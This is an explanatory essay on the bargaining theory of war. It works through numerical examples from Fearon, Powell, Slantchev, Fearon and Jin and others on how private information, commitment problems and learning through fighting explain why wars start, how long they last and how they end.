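# Fighting as a way of learning, and what the end of a conflict shows about its cause

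## Why costly fighting needs an explanation

The bargaining theory of war, which took shape in political science in the mid-1990s, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states have a conflict of interest, and some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting, but something keeps them from reaching it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this theory has displaced an older view in widely used textbooks. On the older view, a state goes to war because it wants something, such as territory or prestige, and expects the gains from victory to outweigh the losses from fighting. Historians could then explain a war by finding the motive. But motives alone don't explain why most pairs of states, including some with serious quarrels, do not fight each other. Lake and Wan conclude that a dispute is necessary for war but not sufficient.

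### The bargaining range

Much of the theory rests on a small model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. They can either agree to divide it, with A getting a share x and B getting 1 − x, or fight. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them cA and cB respectively, whoever wins.

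Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A, on average, and 1 − p − cB to B. A does better from any division with x above p − cA than by fighting. B does better from any division with 1 − x above 1 − p − cB, which means x is below p + cB. So both sides prefer any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight, so a deal that benefits both sides exists as long as fighting costs something.

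If p = 0.6 and the costs are 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If they split it 60–40, in line with their chances of winning, each gets 0.1 more than from war. The two war values add up to only 0.8 because fighting destroys the other 0.2, which a settlement leaves for the parties to share.

In the model, a party's *strength* is its chance of winning if the fight goes to the finish, so p measures A's strength. Raising p to 0.8 moves the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, so A can expect better terms, but the range is as wide as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. *Resolve* is a party's willingness to bear the costs of fighting for what is at stake. It is reflected in cA and cB, because Fearon measures costs relative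 to the value of the prize. A state that cares little about a border province therefore has a high cost, and so low resolve, even if it would lose few soldiers fighting for it.

The result rests on fairly weak assumptions. There must be some true value of p, though the parties need not know it. They must be able to divide the prize finely, and both costs must be above zero. The parties must also not be fond of gambling, meaning that they like half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If they dislike gambling, the range gets wider. Fearon compares leaders who violate this assumption to compulsive gamblers, and thinks few leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

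If all this holds, the most common explanation of war, that a state fought because it expected to gain more than it would lose, does not work. In the example, both parties expect this. A expects to win 0.6 on average at a cost of 0.1, and B expects to win 0.4 at the same cost. Both expect to do better than if they got nothing, but worse than under the 60–40 split. The absence of a world government to stop them doesn't explain much either. Fearon accepts that nothing prevents states from using force, but this doesn't explain why they would choose the costlier way of settling the matter. Whatever division a war produces, both sides would have been better off with the same division and no war, and both know beforehand that fighting will cost them something. An explanation has to identify what kept them from a deal inside the range.

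Fearon asked this about rational states that act as single agents. He did not think all wars fit this description, because leaders misjudge things, and some enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought this second mechanism was very important in practice, but left it out to see what could cause a war without it.

### What can prevent a deal

His first answer is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. *Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength or costs that the other does not. It can close the bargaining range, or at least hide it. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. With costs of 0.1 each, A will accept no less than 0.7 and B no less than 0.5, so together they demand 1.2 from a prize worth 1. In general, no division can satisfy both parties when their estimates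 of their own chances add up to more than 1 + cA + cB.

Fearon argues, though, that ignorance alone doesn't explain war. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, agree on an estimate and avoid the losses of fighting, but each also wants good terms. A party that looks strong gets a better offer, so a weak party has reason to make the same claims as a strong one, and neither side can take the other's claims as evidence of strength.

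Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates of victory added up to well over 100 percent. Much of the disagreement came from things only the Japanese knew, such as how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. Japan's government was willing to compromise and would have gained by correcting the Russian estimate, but it had no good way to do so. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

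Hidden resolve can also lead to war, even when the parties agree about strength. In game theory, a *type* is one of the possible versions of an opponent that a party cannot yet tell apart. Keep p at 0.6 and A's cost at 0.1, and suppose that B is either a resolute type with a cost of 0.1 or an irresolute type with a cost of 0.3. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Both types will accept a demand of 0.7, but only the irresolute type will accept 0.9. If A demands 0.9 and B is resolute, they fight, and A's expected payoff from war is 0.5. Let q be the probability that B is irresolute. The high demand then brings A 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.7 whenever q is above one half. So if A thinks B is more likely irresolute than not, A does best to demand 0.9 and risk war, and a war that results does not mean A made a mistake.

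A cannot find out which type B is by asking, because an irresolute B would also claim to be resolute in order to face a smaller demand. German leaders reasoned much like this in July 1914. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but this had little effect in Berlin.

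Fearon's second explanation is the *commitment problem*, a situation in which some deal would be better for both parties than fighting, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Each side may know the other's strength and resolve perfectly and still refuse the deal, because no court or police force will hold the other to its word. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Giving them up would have been a small loss compared with a war. The Finnish government refused largely because it expected him to use the improved position to press for more, and he had no way to bind himself not to. Most formal versions of this idea depend on an expected shift in power between the parties.

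Fearon also allowed that a prize, such as a throne, might be impossible to divide. He found this explanation less convincing because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

The basic model also excludes a *preference for conflict*, which is the value a party places on fighting or on harming the opponent, apart from what fighting wins. Fearon mentions it only to exclude it, writing that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". A bargaining range is guaranteed when both sides have positive costs, but a party that liked fighting enough could have a net cost of zero or less, and a range would then no longer be guaranteed. Later modellers have mostly kept the exclusion. In Slantchev's *The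 Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), for example, the parties care only about the political settlement and get nothing from the battles themselves. This simplification is sensible for many wars, but it leaves the formal literature with much less to offer about parties that do have a preference for conflict.

### Beginnings and endings

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in his 1973 book *The Causes of War* that one cannot understand the start of a war separately from its end. In his account, wars begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. An essay from the Hoover Institution quotes his view that war is "the most reliable and most objective test" of who is stronger. The test settles the disagreement, and the nations can then strike a bargain that reflects their actual power. Lehmann, reviewing the book's 2025 edition in *The Paradoxes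 of War*, reports that Blainey also concluded that an innate love of fighting explains no more than an innate love of peace does.

Fearon thought that Blainey was wrong on two points. Blainey attributed the disagreement about strength to irrational moods, so on his account rational states would have nothing to disagree about. And such disagreement is not necessary for war, as shown by the example with two types of B, where both parties put p at 0.6. But one can reject the cause Blainey proposed and still accept his principle that an account of why wars begin must also explain why they end. Scholars were slow to take up this principle. As late as 2003, Chan observed in *Explaining War Termination* that researchers had studied the endings of wars far less than their outbreak.

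Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, turned the principle into two standards for any theory of war. A theory is *complete* if it accounts for both the outbreak and the ending, and *coherent* if, in its account of the ending, fighting has removed the cause. They defend the second standard by arguing that if the parties make peace while the obstacle that supposedly caused the war is still there, then peace was possible despite the obstacle, and it is hard to maintain that the obstacle caused the war.

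Private information does well by both standards, since combat and refused offers can teach the parties what they would not believe before the war. Commitment problems, at least as theorists had usually described them, do badly. If Finland could not trust Stalin's promise before the war, it is not obvious why a few months of battle should make the promise more trustworthy. Fighting clearly solves the problem if it destroys one of the parties, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev reply that most wars don't end that way. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, or 64%, ended without total military victory for either side. The data behind the count separate wars in which one side could no longer keep fighting from wars in which both sides agreed to stop while still able to fight.

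The count is good evidence that a theory of war needs an account of settlement. It is weaker evidence against theories in which wars end by force, because the remaining 37 wars are more than a third of the total, and in those the loser's inability to continue largely explains why the fighting stopped. The standard of coherence may also be a little too strict. A new government or an outside guarantor can remove an obstacle that the fighting did not, and ending a war this way doesn't change what caused it.

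Still, in 67 wars the parties failed to agree at the start but later agreed, though both could have kept fighting. Presumably something changed in between, and that change should be a clue to what had prevented agreement. Such a clue would be valuable because the causes of war are so hard to observe. Lake and Wan point out that if the states in a dispute cannot see each other's private information, outside observers cannot see it either. Outsiders can, however, see when the fighting stopped, on what terms, and after how many refused offers. Can we infer the cause of a war from such an ending, or would different causes have produced the same ending?

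## How fighting and refused offers reveal strength and resolve

In Fearon's model, the parties get one chance to agree, and if they miss it, a single lottery decides the war. Neither side can learn anything or change its mind during the fighting. The model can show why a war might start, but not why one would stop short of victory, because every war in it ends with one side winning.

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected to treating war as an alternative to bargaining. He wrote that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, not because they have become unable to fight. Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted only 64%, though some of the difference may depend on whether a surrender counts as an agreement. If most wars do end by agreement, the question is why the parties had to fight before they could agree.

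Wagner distinguished two readings of the lottery, in passages quoted by Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes on the article. The lottery may represent a fight to the finish after a rejected ultimatum, in which case it has little to do with most historical wars. Or it may represent what each state expects from a war in which bargaining continues, including the terms of the final settlement and the losses suffered before reaching it. The second reading is more realistic, but the model then doesn't explain where those expectations come from.

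Wagner's account drew on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who distinguished "absolute war", fought to disarm the enemy, from the more limited wars that states usually fight. In a limited war, an army can attack to change the enemy's expectations about how an absolute war would go. Wagner compared such fighting to an experiment that tests rival hypotheses about the outcome of a fight to the finish. But he didn't work out how rational parties would bargain during the fighting, as Langlois and Langlois (2011) point out in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* Other theorists took up that problem in the next few years.

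### Rising offers

In Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), one party, A, makes all the offers, and the other, B, has private information. If B accepts an offer, the conflict ends. If B refuses, they fight a round in which both suffer losses and either may collapse, leaving the whole prize to the other. If both survive, A makes another offer.

The earlier example with a resolute and an irresolute B shows how this works. Suppose that in each round B collapses with probability 0.3, A collapses with probability 0.2, and otherwise both survive. Each round costs A 0.05, a resolute B 0.05, and an irresolute B 0.15. A fight to the finish then lasts two rounds on average and A wins it 60 percent of the time, so the chances of winning and the average total costs are the same as before. Fighting to the finish is worth 0.3 to a resolute B and 0.1 to an irresolute one.

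Suppose A offers B 0.2 of the prize and then, if neither has collapsed after a round of fighting, offers 0.3. An irresolute B that refuses the first offer has a 0.2 chance of winning everything because A collapses and a 0.5 chance of reaching the second offer, but it loses 0.15 by fighting the round. Refusing is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.2, the same as accepting, and a slightly larger first offer would make accepting better. A resolute B loses only 0.05 by fighting, so refusing is worth 0.3 and it fights. A then knows which type it faces. *Screening* means making offers that weaker types accept and stronger types refuse, so that the response reveals the type.

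A could avoid fighting by offering 0.3 at the start and keeping 0.7. If it screens, it keeps 0.8 when B is irresolute and gets 0.6 on average when B is resolute, after allowing for the round of fighting. With q again the probability that B is irresolute, screening brings A 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), which is more than 0.7 whenever q is above one half. A therefore still risks war when it thinks B is probably irresolute, but only a short war. The chance to keep talking also helps the irresolute B. It would have accepted 0.1 under an ultimatum, but now it can hold out for 0.2 because it knows that A will improve the offer after a refusal.

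Powell found the same pattern whether the hidden information was about the costs of fighting or about military strength. A's offers rise as the fighting goes on. Types with high costs accept early because waiting hurts them more, and types with weak armies accept early because they are more likely to collapse before a better offer comes. Tougher types hold out for better terms and, by fighting longer, run a greater risk of collapse.

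Some of them do wait, though. If A is 90 percent sure that B is irresolute, it does best to open at 0.15, before going to 0.2 and 0.3. If an irresolute B always accepted the opening offer, a refusal would prove that B was resolute, and A would go straight to 0.3. Refusing would then be worth 0.2 to an irresolute B, more than the 0.15 offered, so an irresolute B must sometimes bluff by refusing. But it can't always bluff, since A would then have no reason to make the offer. With these numbers, an irresolute B refuses one time in nine, and a refusal raises A's belief that B is resolute from 0.1 to 0.5, so A still can't tell whether B is resolute or bluffing.

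### Battle results and refusals

In this example A learned about B's resolve only from B's refusals, because both types of B were equally likely to survive a round. If A is instead unsure of B's strength, B's survival is also evidence, because weak armies collapse more often.

B can manipulate what A learns from refused offers much more easily than what A learns from fighting. A weak B has a reason to refuse an offer just as a strong one would, but it can't decide to fight as well as a strong one. For this reason, Wagner thought that combat largely bypasses the problem of misrepresentation and gives the parties information they could not get from talk. In Powell's model, however, A learns from both kinds of evidence at once, because B has refused an offer and then survived the fighting that followed.

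Suppose A initially believes B is strong with probability 0.25. A strong B survives a round with probability 0.9 and a weak B with probability 0.6. Out of 1,000 such opponents, 250 would be strong and 750 weak. After one round, 225 of the strong ones and 450 of the weak ones would be left, so the chance that a surviving opponent is strong is 225 out of 675, or one third.

Now suppose A makes an offer before each round. A strong B always refuses it, and a weak B accepts half the time. Of the 750 weak opponents, 375 settle and 375 fight, and 225 of those who fight survive. Since 225 strong opponents also survive, A's belief that B is strong is 0.5 after one round. Repeating the calculation for later rounds gives the following beliefs.

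| Rounds survived | Belief that B is strong, from survival alone | From survival and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Each round B survives multiplies the odds that B is strong by 1.5, which is 0.9 divided by 0.6. Each refusal multiplies them by 2. A would need nine rounds to become 90 percent sure that B is strong from survival alone, but needs only three when it also counts the refusals.

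But the 1.5 depends on the armies, while the 2 depends on what weak opponents choose to do. A refusal would teach A nothing if weak opponents never accepted, and would settle the question if they always did. To know how much a refusal means, A has to know how often a weak opponent would bluff by refusing, which depends in turn on how A will respond to refusals. Wagner was right to see the absence of this circularity in combat as an advantage, but it doesn't follow that combat teaches A more.

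### Offers from both sides

Slantchev concluded that the two sides usually learn more from bargaining than from fighting. In his 2003 model, B can make offers too, and either side can lose a battle without collapsing. The two sides fight over a row of military objectives, one battle at a time. Each victory moves A a step closer to winning the war, each defeat moves it a step back, and whoever gets to the end of the row takes the whole prize. A's chance of winning a battle is fixed, but only B knows it. A knows that B may be weak, moderately strong or very strong.

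If A also knew its chance of winning, the parties would agree at once, so luck in battle is not enough to cause fighting. When A doesn't know, and both parties care enough about the future, A opens with an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight a battle, and B makes a counteroffer. A moderately strong B proposes terms that A accepts. A very strong B demands the entire prize, which A is bound to refuse, to show that it is strong enough to risk another battle. This demand is not a *serious offer*, meaning one with some chance of being accepted. They fight again, and A then offers terms good enough for a very strong B. The war therefore ends in agreement after at most two battles, unless one side collapses first.

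A learns more here from the talks than from the battles. For example, A's chance of winning a battle might be 0.7 against a weak B, 0.5 against a moderately strong one and 0.3 against a very strong one, with A initially thinking the three equally likely. If A then loses two battles in a row and has no other information, its belief that B is very strong rises from 0.33 to only 0.59, and it still can't rule out a weak B. B's behaviour in the talks identifies its type exactly, because the refusal rules out a weak B and the impossible demand rules out a moderately strong one.

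A refused offer and a battle can also give A conflicting evidence about B's strength. Suppose B refuses the opening offer and then loses the battle. After the refusal, A thinks B is equally likely to be moderately or very strong. A's victory then lowers its estimate of the chance that B is very strong to 0.375, whereas a defeat would have raised it to 0.58. So A demands more after winning. In some cases a very strong B will then refuse to settle, although it would have settled if it had won the battle. Slantchev sees this as a reason why armies so often try to gain ground just before talks.

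Winning a battle improves A's position as well as its opinion of its chances. If A has an even chance in each battle and both sides are two steps from winning the war, A wins the war half the time. After one success it wins three quarters of the time, even if it has learned nothing about B. Both sides can see who took the objective, so B should lower its expectations as A raises its own, and the bargaining range moves without closing. Some earlier writers thought instead that fighting made agreement harder, because the winning side would raise its demands.

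Slantchev admits that his result depends partly on the model's rule that a party that refuses an offer must make a counteroffer. Real governments can stay silent instead. He suggests that they often put off talks until an armistice because a willingness to talk would reveal so much.

Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, extended their 2002 model, in which each battle uses up the armies' limited resources and so can change the military balance as well as what the parties believe about it. Only the side without private information makes offers. That side may attack because it underestimates the defender, which then fights to show that it need not concede so much. Filson and Werner solved the 2002 version for two types of defender and at most two battles. This is very restrictive, because fighting to learn about an opponent is worthwhile only while that knowledge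 can prevent further fighting. Their later version has more types and more battles, but they solved it numerically, so its results apply to particular values and are not proved in general.

### When offers reveal little

In these models the parties keep making serious offers, but *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) argues that almost all wars include long periods in which they don't. Fearon considers a government that makes offers to a rebel group but can't commit to keeping them. If weak rebels accept an offer that strong ones would refuse, they reveal that they are weak, and the government can then reduce what it gives them. Weak rebels expect this and refuse, so the government can't use offers to tell them from strong ones and has to learn from the fighting.

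This leaves the government learning at the rate in the slower column of the table. After three rounds, it would put the probability that the rebels are strong at 0.53 instead of 0.90. Eventually the expected losses from further fighting outweigh what it might gain by offering less, and it makes an offer that both types accept. This conflict involves both hidden strength and a commitment problem. The government doesn't know how strong the rebels are, and it learns more slowly because they can't trust it.

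Langlois and Langlois raise a different difficulty, which arises even if nobody breaks a promise. In Powell's and Slantchev's models the parties take turns, so a party that refuses an offer suffers the losses of a whole round before the next one. Langlois and Langlois let the parties make and accept offers at any moment. A party that sees its opponent's offers rising can then wait a little longer and lose almost nothing, so neither side gains by making gradual concessions. Instead, both take extreme positions and fight on in the hope that the other will give in, until much of the war is over. They still learn from the passage of time, because a party with low resolve would probably have given in by now. Langlois and Langlois's model does not include uncertainty about military capabilities, so the result bears more on hidden resolve than on hidden strength.

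The number of refused offers is therefore a poor measure of how much two governments learned. If none of the offers was serious, every type of opponent would have refused them, so neither government learned anything from the refusals.

### Parties without secrets

In all these models, one side knows something that the other doesn't. But Smith and Stam (2006) describe their own 2004 model, *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, as one in which the two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a war fought to a decisive end, and neither has private information that explains the difference. They agree to disagree, so neither learns anything new about strength from a refused offer, and they have to learn from battles instead.

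In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts its own at 0.6, which leaves A only 0.4. Suppose A is as confident as if it had fought ten battles and won eight, and B is as confident as if A had won four of the ten. For simplicity, suppose also that the chance of winning a battle is the same as the chance of winning the war. A and B then fight ten real battles, and A wins six. A adds these to its imagined record and gets 14 out of 20, or 0.7. B does the same and gets 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Their estimates of A's chance were 0.4 apart and are now 0.2 apart. The gap would have narrowed by the same amount however many of the battles A had won, because both sides would have added the same results to their records.

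This departs from the usual assumption in game theory, shared by Fearon, that rational parties with the same information hold the same beliefs. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that a model without this assumption can be mathematically consistent, but reject what Smith and Stam said about the assumption's limitations. Smith and Stam disagreed in a reply. Different starting beliefs seem reasonable when nobody has much experience to go on, as with a new weapon or an army that has never fought. But one can explain almost any war by supposing that the parties' beliefs differed enough, so the explanation needs some evidence of what they believed beforehand.

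### How close beliefs must be

*Convergence* is the narrowing of the parties' beliefs about how further fighting would go. It doesn't have to be complete for them to settle. With costs of 0.1 each, a bargaining range exists as long as the parties' estimates of A's chance differ by no more than 0.2. After the ten battles they differ by exactly that much. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and will accept 0.6 of the prize. B thinks its own chance is 0.5 and will accept 0.4, so they can settle on a 60–40 split.

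The more costly fighting is, the more the two sides can disagree and still settle. If fighting cost each side 0.05, their beliefs would have to come within 0.1 of each other, which would take thirty battles in this example. If it cost each side 0.2, they would have had a bargaining range before the first battle, but they might not settle at once. After the ten battles, A expects to win seven of the next ten, which would make B more pessimistic and willing to accept less. A will keep fighting if the expected gain from this exceeds the cost of the fighting.

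According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once the parties can learn nothing more from it. He argues that they need to agree on the relative likelihood of different outcomes, not on who will eventually win. In his model, a war can end by agreement without either side believing it is beaten, whereas many earlier writers thought the military trend first had to be clear to both sides.

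A state may also fight without expecting to win. The irresolute B of the first example would probably have lost a fight to the finish, which was worth only 0.1 to it, but it got at least 0.15 because A thought it might be resolute. Slantchev argues that a weak state can gain in the same way from a short war against a stronger one that overestimates it. Hidden information may therefore have caused a war even if both governments expected the same side to win. The governments may also have learned enough to settle even if they still disagreed about who would win when they stopped fighting.

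## How long fighting over hidden information should last

Since the Second World War, the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months and the median civil war eight years, according to Fearon and Jin (2021), *Armed Conflict Bargaining*. The longest civil war lasted more than 60 years. If governments and rebels fight because they don't know enough about each other, it is odd that they take so long to learn it. The examples in the previous section avoided this problem by fixing the amount of fighting between offers. But a government can make a new offer every week, or even every day, and if each refusal teaches it something, it should know enough to settle within a few weeks.

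### Why frequent offers should end a war quickly

The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. The seller would like to charge the keenest buyers a high price and then cut it for everyone else. But buyers who expect a price cut soon will wait for it, so the seller makes few sales at the high price and has to cut it almost at once. According to the *Coase conjecture*, a party that can't stop itself from soon making a better offer can't screen, and it settles almost immediately on terms close to what the toughest type would accept.

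This applies to the earlier example in which A was 90 percent sure that B was irresolute and offered 0.15, then 0.2, then 0.3. An irresolute B might accept 0.15 because waiting for a better offer meant fighting a full round.

Now suppose A can make ten offers in the time one round took, with the losses and risks between offers reduced to match. An irresolute B that expects an offer of 0.3 after a tenth of a round will refuse anything below 0.287. One offer earlier, it will refuse anything below 0.274, and so on back to the start. A now offers 0.262, 0.274, 0.287 and then 0.3, and the war lasts at most three tenths of a round instead of two rounds. With a hundred offers per round, A opens at 0.296 and reaches 0.3 within three hundredths of a round.

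A would do better if it could promise to stay at 0.15 for a long time. But once B has refused, A thinks B is more likely to be resolute, and waiting hurts A too, so A would gain by breaking the promise. B knows this, so it doesn't believe the promise. Economists had the same problem with strikes. Fearon and Jin mention that in 1989 Oliver Hart found it hard to explain why real strikes last as long as they do.

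Powell's 2004 model gave this result for war. He let the parties exchange many offers before each battle. If B was hiding only its costs, the chance of any battle approached zero as the number of offers grew. If B was hiding its strength, they might have to fight at least one. Powell proposed using this difference to tell the two kinds of private information apart. If parties could negotiate freely but still fought, they were probably uncertain about strength, not costs. *Words of War*, a book on wartime negotiation, points out that the distinction depends on assuming that no meaningful time passes between offers. Real governments need some time to prepare an offer, though Fearon and Jin doubt that this is the main reason wars last as long as they do.

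One battle is much less than eight years of fighting. Powell did not work out how much fighting hidden strength could cause if offers and battles both came in quick succession. Fearon wrote in a 2007 paper that, on Powell's account, such a war would be short, but he and Jin later showed that it could last a long time.

### Offers that a party would regret

If B hides only its costs, A doesn't know what B will accept but knows what fighting is worth to itself. If B hides its strength, A knows neither. Fearon and Jin compare the second case to buying a used car, where the seller's private knowledge affects what the car is worth to the buyer. A buyer whose offer is accepted may find out that the car is bad.

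For example, suppose A has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak B and a 0.4 chance of beating a strong one, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Against a weak B, fighting is worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives B between 0.1 and 0.3. Against a strong B, fighting is worth 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives B between 0.5 and 0.7.

These ranges don't overlap. If A offers 0.4, a strong B will refuse and a weak B may accept. But if B accepts, A learns that B is weak and that it has agreed to keep 0.6 when fighting was worth 0.7. Fearon and Jin call this *ex post regret*. The problem didn't arise in the example with hidden costs, because fighting was worth 0.5 to A against either type. Giving B 0.3 left A with 0.7, so A was better off settling whichever type accepted.

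Regret slows settlement because a strong B holds out for 0.5, while A doesn't want to give a weak B more than 0.3. A weak B will take 0.3 only if waiting for 0.5 is risky enough. If there is an even chance that one side wins the war before the better offer comes, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 to a weak B, the same as settling now. If a fight to the finish would last a year on average, that chance reaches one half after 8.3 months. Making offers more often doesn't shorten this delay.

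With hidden costs, frequent offers ended the war quickly because A gained from every acceptance and wanted one soon. But when B's strength is hidden, A is in no hurry for a weak B to accept an offer between 0.3 and 0.5. A makes these offers only because a strong B won't settle for less than 0.5, and if a weak B were likely to accept them, A would do better to raise its offers more slowly. In equilibrium, a weak B therefore almost always refuses them, and A learns very little from each refusal.

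Suppose A initially thinks B is weak with probability 0.75, and that both types of B are equally likely to survive a given period of fighting. Fearon and Jin's results imply that, with very frequent offers, half of these disputes end almost at once, when a weak B accepts an offer of about 0.2. In the other half, the war goes on, and A now thinks the two types are equally likely. A's offer takes 8.3 months to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and another 8.3 months to reach 0.5. Almost no one accepts before the end of those 17 months. By then, three quarters of the wars have ended in victory for one side.

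Even an ideal mediator could not prevent all of this fighting. A would refuse to give every B the 0.5 that a strong B demands, because A would keep only 0.5 and fighting is worth 0.6 to it on average. The mediator therefore has to penalize claims to be strong. If the mediator could hold both parties to any terms, the best arrangement in this example would give a weak B 0.34 at once and a strong B 0.5 after about six months of fighting, provided neither side had won by then. No such mediator exists, but the result shows that hidden strength can cause fighting without any particular rules about who makes offers and when.

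### From days to years

Fearon and Jin calculated how long wars would last in several cases. They treat the prize as a continuing income, such as tax revenue, and have a government make offers to a rebel group. In the first two cases in the table below, the government initially believes there is a 0.75 probability that the rebels are weak. A fight to the finish would last a year on average. During the fighting, the government gets 0.3 of the income, while strong rebels get 0.5 and weak ones 0.1. The averages are for disputes in which the rebels refuse the first offer.

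| What the rebels hide | Offers | Average war | Longest possible war | Wars ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | Monthly | 2 months | 3 months | 84% |
| Costs only | Daily | Under 3 days | 3 days | 99% |
| Costs, and a 0.51 or 0.49 chance of winning | Monthly | 4.4 months | 9 months | 65% |
| Costs, and a 0.51 or 0.49 chance of winning | Daily | 3 months | 7 months | 73% |
| Ability to survive an insurgency | Monthly | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 69% |
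| Ability to survive an insurgency | Weekly | 3.0 years | 8.5 years | 73% |

When the rebels hide only their costs, the length of the war depends almost entirely on how often the government makes offers. If they also hide a difference of two percentage points in their chance of winning, the average war with monthly offers becomes more than twice as long. With daily offers, the longest possible war goes from three days to about seven months.

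Such a small difference matters because the winner keeps the income for good, while the fighting would last only about a year. Fighting therefore destroys only a small part of what is at stake, so the bargaining range is narrow. The government would rather give weak rebels up to about 0.50 of the income than fight them. Strong rebels insist on about 0.51, which the government would regret offering to weak ones.

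In the insurgency, the rebels have no chance of overthrowing the government. The government would take three years on average to crush weak rebels and could never crush strong ones. Both types bear the same costs, so they differ only in their ability to survive. Making offers weekly instead of monthly shortens the average war by only about five months.

Here the government also learns from the rebels' survival, as in the earlier table of beliefs. When offers are very frequent, the longest possible war is at most half as long as it would be if the government learned nothing from survival and the time limits were otherwise the same. This learning also makes war more likely to begin, because weak rebels are more likely to refuse the first few offers. But once fighting has begun, they are more likely to accept a deal before it is over.

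These figures show that hidden strength can cause years of fighting, but not that it caused the long civil wars that actually happened. In the insurgency with monthly offers, half of the wars end within 1.3 years, while the actual median is eight years. Fearon and Jin consider their model too simple to fit to data, and other parameter values would give other durations. The difference between the cases is more informative than any of the durations because it comes from whether the government would regret some of its offers.

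### When settlements should come

The *settlement hazard* is the chance that an ongoing conflict is settled in the next short period. In Fearon and Jin's model, it is U-shaped. The hazard starts high because many weak rebels accept one of the first few offers. It then falls as the government's offers get closer to those it would regret, and rises sharply at the end, when the government offers enough to satisfy even strong rebels. In the 17-month example, half the disputes end at the start, hardly any end by agreement during the war, and the rest are settled together at the end.

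The hazard is also U-shaped when the rebels hide only their costs, but the war ends within days or months. So a U shape by itself doesn't show what the rebels were hiding. Some models of hidden information don't have a U-shaped hazard. *A duration estimator for a continuous time war of attrition game* (2020) uses a game in which two players, each either weak or strong, compete for a prize until one quits or time runs out. Strong players never quit, and weak ones become more likely to quit as time passes.

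A U shape would also be hard to see in real wars. Each war ends only once, so researchers must estimate the hazard from many wars. If governments reach their final offers at different times, the rise in the hazard at the end of each war will be spread out in the combined data. Mixing wars that are easy to settle with wars that are hard to settle can also make the hazard appear to fall, even if it is constant in each war.

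### Deals that can be withdrawn

All this assumes the government must keep to an offer once the rebels accept it. If the government can withdraw the deal, weak rebels refuse offers that would reveal their weakness, as in Fearon's 2007 model. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, because agreeing to one demand leads to a larger one.

Fearon explains why the government can't solve this by paying weak rebels enough at the start to make up for worse terms later. Suppose weak rebels have a 0.9 chance of surviving each month of war, and both sides value next month's income at 99 percent of this month's. By his formula, the first month's payment would have to be about 81 times what the rebels get from a month of fighting. But strong rebels would accept any payment larger than a month's income from fighting and then go back to war, so a payment large enough for the weak rebels would attract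 the strong ones too, and the government still couldn't tell them apart.

The government then has to learn from the fighting alone. By Fearon and Jin's formula for very frequent offers, the longest possible war in the insurgency from the table lasts about 13 years when the government can withdraw a deal, compared with about eight and a half when it can't. The government doesn't make a serious offer until it is about 97 percent sure that the rebels are strong. It waits that long because peace would leave it with 55 percent of the income, while crushing weak rebels would give it all of it.

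During those years the government's beliefs change steadily, but its offers don't have to change at all. It can repeat a demand that everyone knows the rebels will refuse, and then suddenly offer 0.45, which both types accept. The income was divisible all along and the government was learning the whole time, but an outside observer might think that the government had a change of heart, or that the two sides had only just found a way to divide what they were fighting over.

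This result depends partly on what weak rebels expect after they reveal themselves. In the 13-year case, they expect the government to push them down to the least they would accept. Fearon and Jin also consider rebels who expect the best terms the government would accept rather than fight. If the government is confident enough that the rebels are weak, the war then begins with a short period of serious bargaining. The offers rise until the government would regret raising them further, and a long period without serious offers follows. The settlement hazard is zero during that period, but was very low rather than zero when deals were binding.

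But the inability to keep promises doesn't always make matters worse. In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020) study a government that doesn't know how strong the rebels are and gradually wears them down by fighting. They also find that wars can be long, but in their model the fighting alternates with settlement offers. Making the government better able to commit, or less uncertain about the rebels' strength, may make war more likely.

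### Fixed demands without hidden strength

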